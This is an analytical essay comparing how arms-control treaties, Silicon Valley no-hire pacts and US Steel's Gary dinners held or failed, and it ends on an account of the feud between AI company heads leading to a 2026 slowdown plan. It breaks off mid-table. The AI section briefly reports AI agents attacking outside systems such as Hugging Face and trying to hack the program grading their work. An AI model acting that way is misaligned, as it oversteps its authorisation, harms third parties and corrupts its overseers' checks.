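Reagan left office in January 1989 and Gorbachev in December 1991, but the INF Treaty stayed in force until August 2019. Several other agreements outlasted the leaders who made them, some by decades. This counts against the idea that friendship between two leaders keeps an agreement in force, though friendship may still help them reach one. It doesn't explain what did keep the agreements in force, or why most of them eventually ended.

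### The test ban and SALT II

Neither of the leaders who made the 1963 test ban was still in power 15 months later. Their successors, Lyndon Johnson and Leonid Brezhnev, never met. Yet neither country has tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere, in space or under water since, and the treaty is still in force.

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty also survived breaches. It forbids underground explosions that spread radioactive debris beyond the tester's borders. In January 1965, a Soviet explosion meant to dig a reservoir broke through the surface, and debris drifted over Japan. The US government asked for an explanation, the Soviet government answered that the leak was insignificant, and the Americans let the matter drop. Some American underground tests leaked too. Each side could see the other's leaks, but neither thought they were worth losing the treaty over.

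SALT II is a stranger case because the Senate never approved it. Reagan had campaigned against it, but in 1982 he said the United States would do nothing to undercut existing arms agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he chose to dismantle an old missile submarine to keep a new one from putting the country over a SALT II ceiling. The Soviet Union stayed near its existing total of about 2,500 missiles and bombers, although it never made the cut to 2,250 that ratification would have required.

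The ceilings lasted because they suited both governments for a while, even though the two had very little trust in each other. The United States had few new weapons ready that would have exceeded the ceilings, and its military chiefs worried that the Soviet Union, whose missile factories were already running, could expand faster. Satellites could count most of the weapons the ceilings limited.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept to SALT II through the worst years of the 1980s. In May 1986, six months after the Geneva summit, Reagan announced that he would no longer follow the SALT limits, although he was getting on better with a Soviet leader than he ever had. He accused Moscow of encrypting its missile test data and of building a second new type of ICBM when the treaty allowed only one. Moscow said the missile was a permitted upgrade of an old one. That November, the United States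 equipped one more bomber with cruise missiles than the treaty allowed.

### The cuts of 1991

The best test of agreement without verification came in autumn 1991. On 27 September George H. W. Bush telephoned Gorbachev to warn him of an upcoming announcement, and on 5 October Gorbachev called back with his answer. History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* describes the transcripts of both calls. Instead of signing a treaty, each president said what he would do. Together with a later statement by Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, these promises became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

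Bush's and Gorbachev's pledges mainly covered tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range weapons for use on or near a battlefield, such as artillery shells and depth charges. Bush promised to eliminate all the ground-launched ones, take nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, and cut the stockpile of gravity bombs by about two-thirds. Gorbachev largely matched him. *Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary* also lists a one-year halt to nuclear tests and a plan to cut the Soviet armed forces by 700,000 people in five years. The Soviet Union planned to finish eliminating nuclear artillery shells and tactical missile warheads by 2000.

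By January 1992 the Soviet Union no longer existed. Yeltsin, Gorbachev's bitter rival, repeated the Soviet pledges and promised somewhat deeper cuts in air-launched weapons. If Gorbachev had made his promises mainly out of regard for Bush, Yeltsin would have had little reason to adopt them.

Sokov and Potter suggest in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* that after the failed coup of August 1991, both governments feared the disintegrating Soviet Union would lose control of the nuclear weapons scattered across it. A nationalist group in Azerbaijan had already tried to seize some. Both governments also wanted to save money, and the American military had less use for tactical nuclear weapons with the Cold War ending. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had drafted a plan to eliminate all the tactical weapons at sea, but civilians at the Pentagon insisted on keeping some cruise missile warheads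 in storage.

The initiatives are a weaker test of trust than they first appear, because Bush was giving up weapons he mostly no longer wanted and would have lost little if Gorbachev had not responded. Rapport probably helped Gorbachev respond within eight days, which is very fast for a decision of this size. Sokov and Potter think that Gorbachev, who was in political danger at home, wanted to raise his standing with Bush.

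### Nobody could check

Gorbachev had also proposed negotiating a binding treaty on tactical weapons, with verification. The United States was not ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union soon collapsed. The initiatives therefore had no inspections, data exchange or agreed definitions.

The Americans and Russians soon disagreed over the meaning of "central storage", where some of the warheads were supposed to go. The Americans took it to mean depots far from ship and missile bases, but the Russians included any depot run by the defence ministry's nuclear custody department. Many of those were on the bases, so a Russian warhead could be in "central storage" yet close to the submarine that would carry it.

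No one had said how many tactical weapons there were to begin with, either. From 1997 the two sides exchanged percentages through a council set up by NATO and Russia, but that stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999. In 2004 Russia announced that it had cut Soviet tactical weapons by 75 per cent. If the Soviet Union had 22,000 of them in 1991, as one unofficial estimate suggests, 5,500 would remain, but if it had 15,000, 3,750 would remain. The difference of 1,750 is more than all the strategic warheads that a later treaty, New START, allowed Russia to deploy.

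Russia's view of its obligations also shifted. In 2004, six months after calling its work "almost complete", it said the initiatives had been a goodwill gesture that did not bind it. In 2007 a Russian general said the cuts had gone further than Gorbachev and Yeltsin had promised. In 2018 the foreign ministry said the initiatives "remain fully relevant". Sokov and Potter think Russia most likely finished its cuts two or three years after saying the initiatives no longer bound it, so its statements are weak evidence of what it did with the weapons.

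Sokov and Potter nevertheless call the initiatives a success and credit them with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons, deeper cuts than any treaty has achieved. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* puts the number withdrawn from service at perhaps 17,000. The two estimates may measure different things, and there is no official record to reconcile them.

Bush and Gorbachev had signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) two months before the initiatives. It was about 700 pages long with its annexes, took nine years to negotiate, and did not come into force until December 1994. By then neither man was in office and the Soviet Union had broken up. But the treaty provided for inspectors and regular declarations, and both sides met its limits on schedule in 2001. The informal initiatives got results sooner, but only the treaty left a record that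 each side could rely on.

### Warm leaders and the end of the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty of 1972 lasted through six changes of American president and a serious Soviet violation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, although the treaty allowed early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards. Moscow insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, admitted that it was "a clear violation", and by 1991 the Soviets had begun taking it down, according to the New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*.

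The ABM Treaty ended at a friendlier time. After first meeting Vladimir Putin, the Russian president, in June 2001, George W. Bush told reporters he had looked him in the eye and got "a sense of his soul". In November he received Putin at his Texas ranch and offered to cut the American arsenal by two-thirds without a formal agreement, citing the initiatives of 1991. Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a binding treaty. The next month, Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States was leaving the ABM Treaty, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002.

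Bush wanted to build defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea and Iran, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited a nationwide defence against missiles from any country. He did not accuse Russia of cheating, and more confidence in Putin would not have removed his objection to the treaty.

Putin called the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. His relationship with Bush may have helped keep his reaction mild, though Russia was also weak at the time and still had far more missiles than any planned shield could stop. He did get the treaty on warheads he wanted. The Moscow Treaty of May 2002 limited each country to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, but it was only a few paragraphs long and had no verification rules of its own. Sokov and Potter report that Russian experts widely regard it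 as an unnecessary concession. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

### Accusations over the INF Treaty

In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, including that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire cruise missiles, but neither side persuaded the other.

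INF inspections ended in 2001, but they probably would not have settled the quarrel even if they had continued. Russia admitted that the missile existed and said it could fly only 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's minimum of 500. An inspector looking at a canister on a base cannot tell how far the missile inside would fly. American intelligence officials said Russia had tested the missile to a long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for weapons meant for ships, and to a short range from a mobile one. They could not have proved this publicly without revealing how they knew.

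Donald Trump, who had often said he wanted to get along with Putin, became president in 2017. Sokov and Potter cite unofficial reports that Putin proposed to him at a meeting that both countries recommit to the INF Treaty, New START and two European security agreements. Nothing came of it. Trump gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. His officials also complained that China, which had never joined, had built large numbers of the missiles that the treaty barred the United States from having.

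### New START before and after February 2026

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's president from 2008 to 2012, signed New START in April 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and both declared their numbers every six months. The two presidents got on well, but in August 2025 Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia because of remarks by Medvedev.

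Both countries stayed in the treaty after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, even though relations between Obama and Putin were bad. The Federation of American Scientists noted that an American government report found both in full compliance in 2020. Russian officials did have complaints. They wanted to be able to check regularly that the Americans had not reversed changes to the missile tubes on their submarines, according to The War Zone's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*. Joe Biden and Putin had no particular liking for each other, but they extended the treaty for five years in 2021, within weeks of Biden taking office.

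Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* describes this as an attempt to discourage American aid to Ukraine. Russia said it would keep to the numerical limits, and it seems mostly to have done so. Its last declaration, in September 2022, gave 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. Without inspections or new declarations, American officials could not rule out a small violation. In early 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for parts of 2024, but was highly confident that there had been no large breach, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*.

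In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators in 2010, called this a "handshake between the two presidents" (The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*). Trump at first called it a good idea, but by January he was saying "If it expires, it expires". The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and Trump wrote that day that experts should instead work on "a new, improved and modernized Treaty".

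*New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Washington never formally answered Putin's offer. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding, which the Kremlin confirmed but American officials did not. Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told parliament that Russia would observe the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them.

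Little has happened since. In August a source told Kommersant that the two governments were not holding any dialogue on arms control (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes Putin's spokesman as saying that a replacement would need "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations". On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, met in Shenzhen. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's sentence that a nuclear war cannot be won, and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no limits or timetable, and Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). As of December, the United States was still not negotiating with Russia or China, according to the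 Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

Trump called Putin "my friend" in Shenzhen and has often boasted of their rapport, the Associated Press reports in *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Their rapport has not yet produced any limits on weapons, but both countries may still be under the old ceilings. Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, gives the last totals they exchanged as 659 deployed missiles and bombers for the United States and 540 for Russia, and notes that satellites can count these. Satellites are much less useful for counting the warheads on each missile.

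### Comparing the endings

| Agreement | Leaders' relationship | Verification | Years in force | Cause of the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Kennedy and Khrushchev: wary | Each side's own sensors | 1963 to now | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty | Nixon and Brezhnev: businesslike | Satellites | 1972–2002 | US wanted missile defences |
| SALT II | Carter and Brezhnev: strained | Satellites | Never; largely observed 1979–86 | US left, alleging violations |
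| INF Treaty | Reagan and Gorbachev: warm | Satellites; inspectors until 2001 | 1988–2019 | US left over a Russian missile, also citing China |
| START I | Bush and Gorbachev: good | Satellites and inspectors | 1994–2009 | Reached the end of its term |
| 1991 initiatives | Bush and Gorbachev, then Yeltsin: good | None agreed | 1991 onwards, never legally binding | No clear end; Russia's position has varied |
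| Moscow Treaty | George W. Bush and Putin: warm at first | None of its own | 2003–11 | New START replaced it |
| New START | Obama and Medvedev: good | Satellites; inspectors until 2020 | 2011–26 | Reached the end of its extended term |

The eight agreements are too few, and limited too many different things, for averages to mean much. The longest-lasting one came from two leaders whose only meeting went badly, but it also required less of its signatories than any other. None of the others ended because the leaders who signed it left office, and the ABM Treaty ended while the two presidents then in office were on good terms.

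The table can't show whether inspection makes agreements last longer. Governments insist on inspectors when the other side would gain from cheating, so inspected agreements are often the ones under the most strain. A better comparison is between the INF Treaty and New START from 2011 to 2019, when the same two governments belonged to both but inspectors were working only under New START. Each side accepted that the other was complying with New START, while the INF Treaty ended in accusations. This fits the view that inspection prolongs agreements by removing grounds for suspicion. But Russia also seems to have wanted the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, while it had little need to exceed the New START limits.

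The evidence that verification makes a breakdown visible is stronger. Satellites exposed the Krasnoyarsk radar, and American intelligence detected the Russian cruise missile. When Russia refused inspections under New START, the refusal was a warning. By contrast, nobody outside Russia can say whether the 1991 initiatives have broken down. Informal agreements also tend to exclude inspectors. Lewis recalls that when START I was close to expiring in late 2009, the White House suggested that both countries make a brief political promise to stay within its limits. Moscow refused partly because Russia could admit foreign inspectors only under a ratified treaty.

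Exposing a violation does not ensure that the country will correct it. The Soviet Union dismantled the Krasnoyarsk radar because Gorbachev wanted better relations and further treaties more than he wanted the radar, but Russia kept its cruise missile after that violation was exposed.

### When restraint stops being worth it

Changing interests explain much of this, and we can see how in the earlier model of restraint. In the version with good verification, the value of mutual restraint was 3. If we call that value *v*, restraint is worth *vp* − (1 − *p*) and racing is still worth *p* + 1, where *p* is the chance that the rival will hold back. A leader should therefore hold back only if *p* is at least 2/*v*. When *v* is 3, the threshold is two-thirds, as before. If *v* falls to 2.2, he has to be about 91 per cent sure that the rival will hold back. Below 2, he should leave the agreement even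 if he is certain that the rival will comply.

The United States was roughly in this last position with the ABM Treaty in 2001. Its officials did not doubt Russian compliance, but they had come to value missile defence against other countries more than a limit shared with Russia, so neither inspections nor another meeting between Bush and Putin could have helped.

China has had a similar effect on New START. A limit shared with Russia is less useful to Washington if a third country is quickly expanding its arsenal and isn't bound by the treaty. In *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, Kroenig and Marine (2026) cite a projection that China will have 1,500 warheads by 2035 and argue that treaties between only two powers are no longer adequate. American opponents of New START said it left the United States with too few deployed weapons to deter Russia and China together.

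But American interests did not require the decision the United States made in February 2026. Gottemoeller considered the same Chinese build-up and concluded that a one-year extension would have helped the United States deal with Beijing. She also warned the Senate that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could add them faster. Trump himself had said in January that he would make a deal with Russia without China.

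## Personal agreements between company heads: the Silicon Valley no-hire pacts

The head of a company can sometimes commit it to an agreement with one email, while a president who signs an arms treaty still needs the support of a legislature and a military. In the 2000s, the heads of Apple, Google and several other Silicon Valley companies made personal agreements not to recruit one another's employees. They signed no contract and appointed no inspectors, but the pacts lasted until the US Department of Justice began investigating in 2009. The companies settled before trial and admitted no wrongdoing in the government's case, but the lawsuits made public an unusually full record of how rival executives dealt with each other in private.

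### Calls, emails and shared directors

The first pact goes back to the mid-1980s, when the film director George Lucas sold his company's computer division to Steve Jobs, who renamed it Pixar. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Supplemental Motion for Class Certification* (2013), the two companies agreed not to cold-call each other's employees, meaning those who had not applied for a job. Each company would tell the other when it made an offer to one of the other's employees, and would not raise the offer if the current employer made a better one. Lucas said he could not afford a bidding war.

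Jobs later extended the idea to Apple. In February 2005 he heard that Google was recruiting from Apple's web browser team. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told colleagues that Jobs had warned him, "if you hire a single one of these people that means war". Bill Campbell, a friend of Jobs, carried messages between the two sides. He sat on Apple's board, chaired the software company Intuit and advised Google. Campbell soon told Jobs that Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive, had stopped all recruiting from Apple. Apple's head of human resources then told her recruiters not to recruit from Google.

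Apple made the next agreement with Adobe, in May 2005. Adobe's chief executive, Bruce Chizen, proposed covering only senior staff. Jobs answered that Apple's recruiters would then be free to approach everyone else at Adobe, and Chizen immediately agreed to cover all employees. Google had a similar understanding with Intel, whose chief executive, Paul Otellini, sat on Google's board. Google also promised not to cold-call anyone at Intuit, after Campbell asked it to extend a policy that had covered only 18 people there.

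Campbell's friendship with Jobs made it easy to pass on a complaint and get a quick answer, but it is harder to find an executive in the record who gave way because he trusted another. Judge Lucy Koh, who heard the employees' lawsuit, wrote in *In re: High-Tech Employee Antitrust Litigation* (2014) that other chief executives kept to the pacts because they feared Jobs and deferred to him. Chizen had predicted that if he refused, Jobs would poach Adobe's best people just to prove a point. In the earlier model of restraint, a threat like this works by making it less profitable to race, even if neither side thinks well of the other.

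### Why cheating was hard to hide

An engineer approached by a rival's recruiter can forward the message to a manager. If only one in twenty did so, a company that contacted 50 of a rival's employees would have about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of being reported at least once. Google had as many as 800 recruiters in these years, so it could hardly have ignored the pacts for long without its rivals noticing.

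Google punished violations quickly. In 2007 Jobs forwarded Schmidt a message that a Google recruiter had sent to an Apple employee and asked him to stop the recruiting. Google fired the recruiter within the hour, as a "public example". Schmidt apologised to Jobs, who sent the news to an Apple human resources official with a smiley face. When Otellini complained that year, Schmidt promised to dismiss any recruiter who had called Intel employees. Because Google was willing to punish its own recruiters, Apple and Intel had less need to retaliate.

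A company could not always tell whether a rival had broken their agreement, because an employee who left for the rival might have applied for the job without being recruited. In 2006 Jobs complained that Google's phone group was relentlessly recruiting from Apple's iPod group, but Google investigated and found no breach. Otellini wrote to Schmidt about lost staff in May 2006 and again 16 months later, and their understanding remained in place after both complaints. These private exchanges worked much like the commission that handled disputes over the SALT agreements.

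The executives also kept the pacts quiet. Otellini told a colleague that he and Schmidt had only a handshake agreement and that he did not want it widely known. When asked about sharing details of Google's "Do Not Call" list with competitors, Schmidt preferred to do it orally, to avoid a paper trail that someone could use in a lawsuit. This secrecy made the pacts harder to follow, and an Intel recruiter had to ask senior executives whether an agreement with Google existed.

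Personal contact also let Jobs ask for more than a ban on cold calls. In 2006 a Google executive asked him for permission to hire four engineers for a planned centre in Paris. Three had left Apple and the fourth had given notice. Jobs still said he would strongly prefer that Google not hire them, and Google cancelled the centre.

### Two companies that refused

In August 2007, Jobs called Ed Colligan, the head of the handheld computer maker Palm, and proposed that neither company hire the other's employees. He suggested that Apple might otherwise sue Palm over patents. Colligan answered that the plan was "not only wrong, it is likely illegal", and that Palm had patents of its own. Jobs replied that Apple had far more money for lawyers, but Colligan still refused. According to Computerworld, Jobs also complained that Palm was using former Apple executive Jon Rubinstein's knowledge to choose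 whom to recruit.

Facebook's refusal is a better test of rapport, because the people involved had worked together. Sheryl Sandberg left a senior job at Google for Facebook in 2008, when many Google employees were also moving there. That March, Google's recruiting director suggested asking her for a mutual ban on cold calls, and Campbell wrote that Google had to get a truce. In August, Jonathan Rosenberg, a Google executive, told her to "substantially lower the rate" at which Facebook hired from Google. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook refused to limit hiring of Google employees, Sandberg says* (2014) reports her sworn statement that she declined. She had thought Google limited hiring only from companies it shared board members with.

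Facebook was growing quickly and hiring people away from Google, so it probably had more to gain from open competition than from a truce. In the earlier model, no amount of trust is enough to secure a truce in this case. Sandberg knew Google's executives, but that gave her no reason to give up Facebook's advantage.

Google had to compete for employees instead. It had begun making counteroffers within an hour to employees with offers from Facebook, and in 2010 it raised the base salary of all salaried employees by 10 per cent. Google had other reasons for the raise, including that start-ups could not match it. Still, the employees' lawyers could cite it as a sign of how much the pacts had been saving the companies that made them.

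### The government's case and the settlement

In September 2010 the Justice Department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over five pacts, and settled with them the same day. According to the department's *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements*, the settlement barred the companies for five years from making or enforcing any agreement to stop competing for employees. The department brought a separate case against Lucasfilm. The department did not obtain any money for the employees.

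Five software engineers sued in 2011, and the court later let them represent more than 64,000 technical employees. Their expert estimated the lost pay at about $3.05 billion, or roughly $47,500 each. Antitrust law would have tripled any damages a jury awarded. Intuit, Lucasfilm and Pixar settled for $20 million. The other four companies offered $324.5 million, but in August 2014 Koh rejected this as too low. A year later Koh (2015) approved $415 million. Together, the two settlements came to about 14 per cent of the expert's estimate, and the average employee was due about $5,770 from the larger one. iTnews' *How Facebook avoided Google's fate in talent poaching class action* points out that Facebook, which had refused a no-hire pact, was a witness in the case instead of a defendant.

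The companies argued that the pacts had helped them work together on products. Koh found no document linking the pacts to that work, and Chizen conceded that Adobe's pact with Apple went beyond their joint projects.

### Judge Gary's dinners

A century earlier, American steelmakers had relied much more openly on friendship. Elbert Gary, a former judge, chaired US Steel, which controlled about two-thirds of the country's steel production when it was formed in 1901. In November 1907, during a financial panic, he invited executives representing 90 per cent of the industry to dinner at the Waldorf Astoria in New York. In *The Gary Dinners and the Meaning of Concerted Action*, William Page (2009) uses the trial record to reconstruct what followed.

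Gary thought that rivals broke the law only if they exchanged promises about prices, so he told his guests to promise nothing. They formed committees for each product, where members announced the prices they meant to charge. These were usually the same, and some members later said they had felt morally obliged to keep to them. Samuel Benner, who worked for a US Steel subsidiary, testified that they had left the meetings relying on one another, but he answered "Mostly hope" when a lawyer asked whether this was a matter of faith.

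The system held prices up for several months, until smaller producers undercut them to keep their mills busy. In February 1909 Gary announced that US Steel would stop cooperating. Prices fell, and most of the new orders went to US Steel. That October the steelmakers held another dinner, where they gave Gary a silver cup and praised his leadership. Meetings resumed, and prices climbed back to about their old level. The government later argued that US Steel had competed briefly to make the other producers cooperate again. The timing supports this. The smaller producers had cut prices despite the goodwill among the steelmakers, and they apparently stopped because they had spent a few months competing with the largest company in the industry.

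In January 1911 Gary told guests at another dinner that the steelmakers now felt "respect and affectionate regard" for one another, and that a man's honour bound him more tightly than any contract. Four months later Republic Steel cut its price for steel bars. Its president warned his rivals about the cut, out of what he called moral obligation and courtesy, but they still had to lower their own prices.

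The last public gathering took place that May, as a committee of the House of Representatives began hearings on US Steel. In October the government sued to break up the company. Legal pressure probably ended the meetings, although Republic's price cut suggests they were already under strain. In 1920 the Supreme Court held that the dinners had amounted to price fixing. But it refused to break up US Steel, partly because the company's need to persuade its rivals showed that it could not control prices alone.

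### Trust in a person and trust in a company

In *Does Trust Matter?* (1998), the management researchers Akbar Zaheer, Bill McEvily and Vincenzo Perrone studied 107 pairs of buyers and suppliers in electrical equipment manufacturing. They measured separately how far people trusted their contact at the other company and how far they trusted the company itself. The two kinds of trust were related but distinct. Trust in the company was more closely linked to easier negotiations, less conflict and better performance, while trust in the individual had little direct effect.

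This is some evidence against relying on friendship between two executives, though it comes from companies that wanted to trade with each other, and rivals have more reason to cheat. The study also cannot fully separate cause from effect, because a supplier that performs well earns trust.

Personal ties matter more to whether a business relationship survives. Seabright, Levinthal and Fichman (1992) found that attachments between individuals at a company and its auditor made the company less likely to change auditor. Joseph Broschak (2004) found that advertising agencies were more likely to lose a client after the managers who handled the relationship left.

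Chizen stepped down as Adobe's chief executive at the end of 2007, but Adobe was still on Apple's "Do Not Call" list in the summer of 2009. By then the pact was a standing instruction to recruiters as well as an understanding between Jobs and Chizen. This is weak evidence that the pact could outlast the leaders who made it, since Jobs still ran Apple. A name can also stay on a list because nobody deletes it, whereas an advertising agency has to keep winning its client's business.

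### When personal contact is enough

The pacts and the dinners show that company heads can sustain restraint through personal contact, at least for a few years. It helped that a handful of people could speak for all the companies, that breaches were discovered quickly and that companies could retaliate with little harm to themselves. Apple could answer a recruiting raid with one of its own, and US Steel won orders while it was punishing its rivals. Restraint was weaker where these conditions were weaker: Gary could not restrain the smaller steelmakers by appealing to their honour, and Google could not punish Facebook without greater harm to itself.

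The companies also profited from restraint, since each gave up some recruits or orders but saved on wages or earned more per ton of steel. Engineers and steel buyers bore the cost and had no say in the agreements. This is why courts and regulators are suspicious when competitors agree to compete less, even for a stated good purpose, and AI companies that agree to slow down will face the same suspicion. They would also find it harder to catch one another cheating, because a company can train a new model without contacting its rivals, while a recruiter has to contact someone at the rival company.

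## The heads of the AI companies: from rivalry to the September 2026 accord

Steve Jobs could pass a complaint to Google through a friend who advised both Apple and Google. The heads of the leading AI companies are on much worse terms. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI worked together for four years, and Amodei has since said he left OpenAI because he could not trust the people he worked with. Yet in September 2026 Altman endorsed Amodei's plan to slow AI development less than three hours after Amodei published it, so something other than rapport probably led them to agree.

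### Four years at OpenAI

Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016, when it was a small non-profit laboratory dependent on Elon Musk's money. A Wall Street Journal history of the feud, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, traces several quarrels to 2017. Musk asked for a list of what each employee had contributed, and 10 to 20 per cent of the 60 staff then lost their jobs, which Amodei thought needlessly cruel.

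That autumn a policy adviser whom Amodei had hired suggested that OpenAI could coordinate the AI companies and eventually help create an international regime for advanced AI. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now its president, saw a way to raise money and proposed selling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Amodei thought selling it to Russia and China was close to treason, and he considered resigning. OpenAI disputes this version. It told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but never selling the technology to any country, according to 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of the magazine's reporting.

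Amodei's distrust of Altman grew out of smaller incidents. After Musk left in early 2018, Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, would not be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told both men they could dismiss him if he did a bad job. Later he asked Altman which customers had early access to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and Altman sent him a list. By one account, Amodei said he then found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned.

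Altman had complaints too. In 2020 he accused Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also worked at OpenAI, of encouraging colleagues to send the board criticism of him. The siblings denied it, as did the executive he had named as his source. Altman then denied having named her. He had also made several concessions to Amodei, including a promotion and as much publicity as the co-founders received. The Journal's account gives power and credit, as well as safety, as reasons for the break. Amodei was angry, for instance, that nobody had told him about a meeting with Barack Obama.

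When Amodei decided to leave in late 2020, Altman went to his house to ask him to stay. Amodei wanted to report directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. He left within weeks, with his sister and nearly a dozen colleagues, and they founded Anthropic. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that disagreements over safety alone would not have made him leave, and that it is very hard to continue "when you feel that you can't trust someone" (Kanchwala, *'India's AI Summit Was Extremely Disorganised'*). He said he was completely at peace with the split.

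Amodei and Altman had four years to judge each other, compared with the two days Kennedy and Khrushchev had in Vienna, and the contact seems to have destroyed whatever trust they began with. This is some evidence against the idea that rivals mainly need to spend more time together. Because Amodei's low opinion of Altman rests on long experience, a friendly meeting or two is unlikely to change it.

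### Insults and business deals

The feud became more public in 2026. In February Anthropic ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put advertising in its chatbot. Altman called them "clearly dishonest" and said Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people. Less than two weeks later, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked a line of technology leaders in New Delhi to join hands for a photograph. Altman and Amodei were standing side by side but did not join hands. Altman said he had been confused about what to do (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei refused to hold hands*, 2026). Amodei later blamed the event's disorganisation.

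Both explanations may be true, and a photograph is weak evidence anyway. Amodei's message to his staff eight days later is better evidence because he did not write it for the public. OpenAI had just agreed to supply the Pentagon after Anthropic's talks with the department collapsed. In the message, which leaked in early March, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies", according to *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026). He had also compared the legal battle between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin.

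That comparison was unkind to Musk, whose AI company, xAI, is now part of SpaceX. But by May, Fortune was reporting that Anthropic rented a data centre from him. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, has also invested in Anthropic. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chairman, does not appear in the Journal's history of the feud and seems to have kept out of the worst of it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also cooperated directly, running safety tests on each other's models in 2025. Goldman mentions this kind of testing, but still asks how much cooperation to expect when the two leaders get on so badly. The tests suggest that some cooperation is possible without goodwill between the leaders. They also required fairly little of either company, since a company can let a rival test its model without revealing how it trained the model or agreeing to train the next one more slowly.

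### The week before the essay

The first pressure for a slowdown came from inside the companies, with the July staff petition *Pacing the Frontier*. Reports then emerged that AI agents had broken into systems nobody had told them to attack. In the best-known case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

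On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that many researchers at both companies believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance of this within ten years above 10 per cent. Altman told his staff that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, perhaps together with other companies, but he did not know whether they would all agree.

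On Friday a Fortune editor asked Altman why he did not meet Amodei, Musk and Hassabis to make a plan. "I think that will happen," he said (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). He would not announce "private discussions" in advance, and he said that nobody could let egos or profit get in the way. Some of the companies were probably talking before Amodei published anything, which makes the quick endorsements the next day less surprising. Altman did not say who was taking part or what they were discussing.

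### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He said AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that behaved as badly as OpenAI's but was more capable could take over the entire internet. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he argued that an extra year or two would now be useful.

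His plan had three steps:

1. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

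For the third step, he ranked possible agreements by difficulty. ABC News reported that he thought a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. He thought testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still.

The replies came quickly, and Berkowitz gives the times:

| Eastern time | Who | Public statement | What he offered |
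|---|---|---|---|
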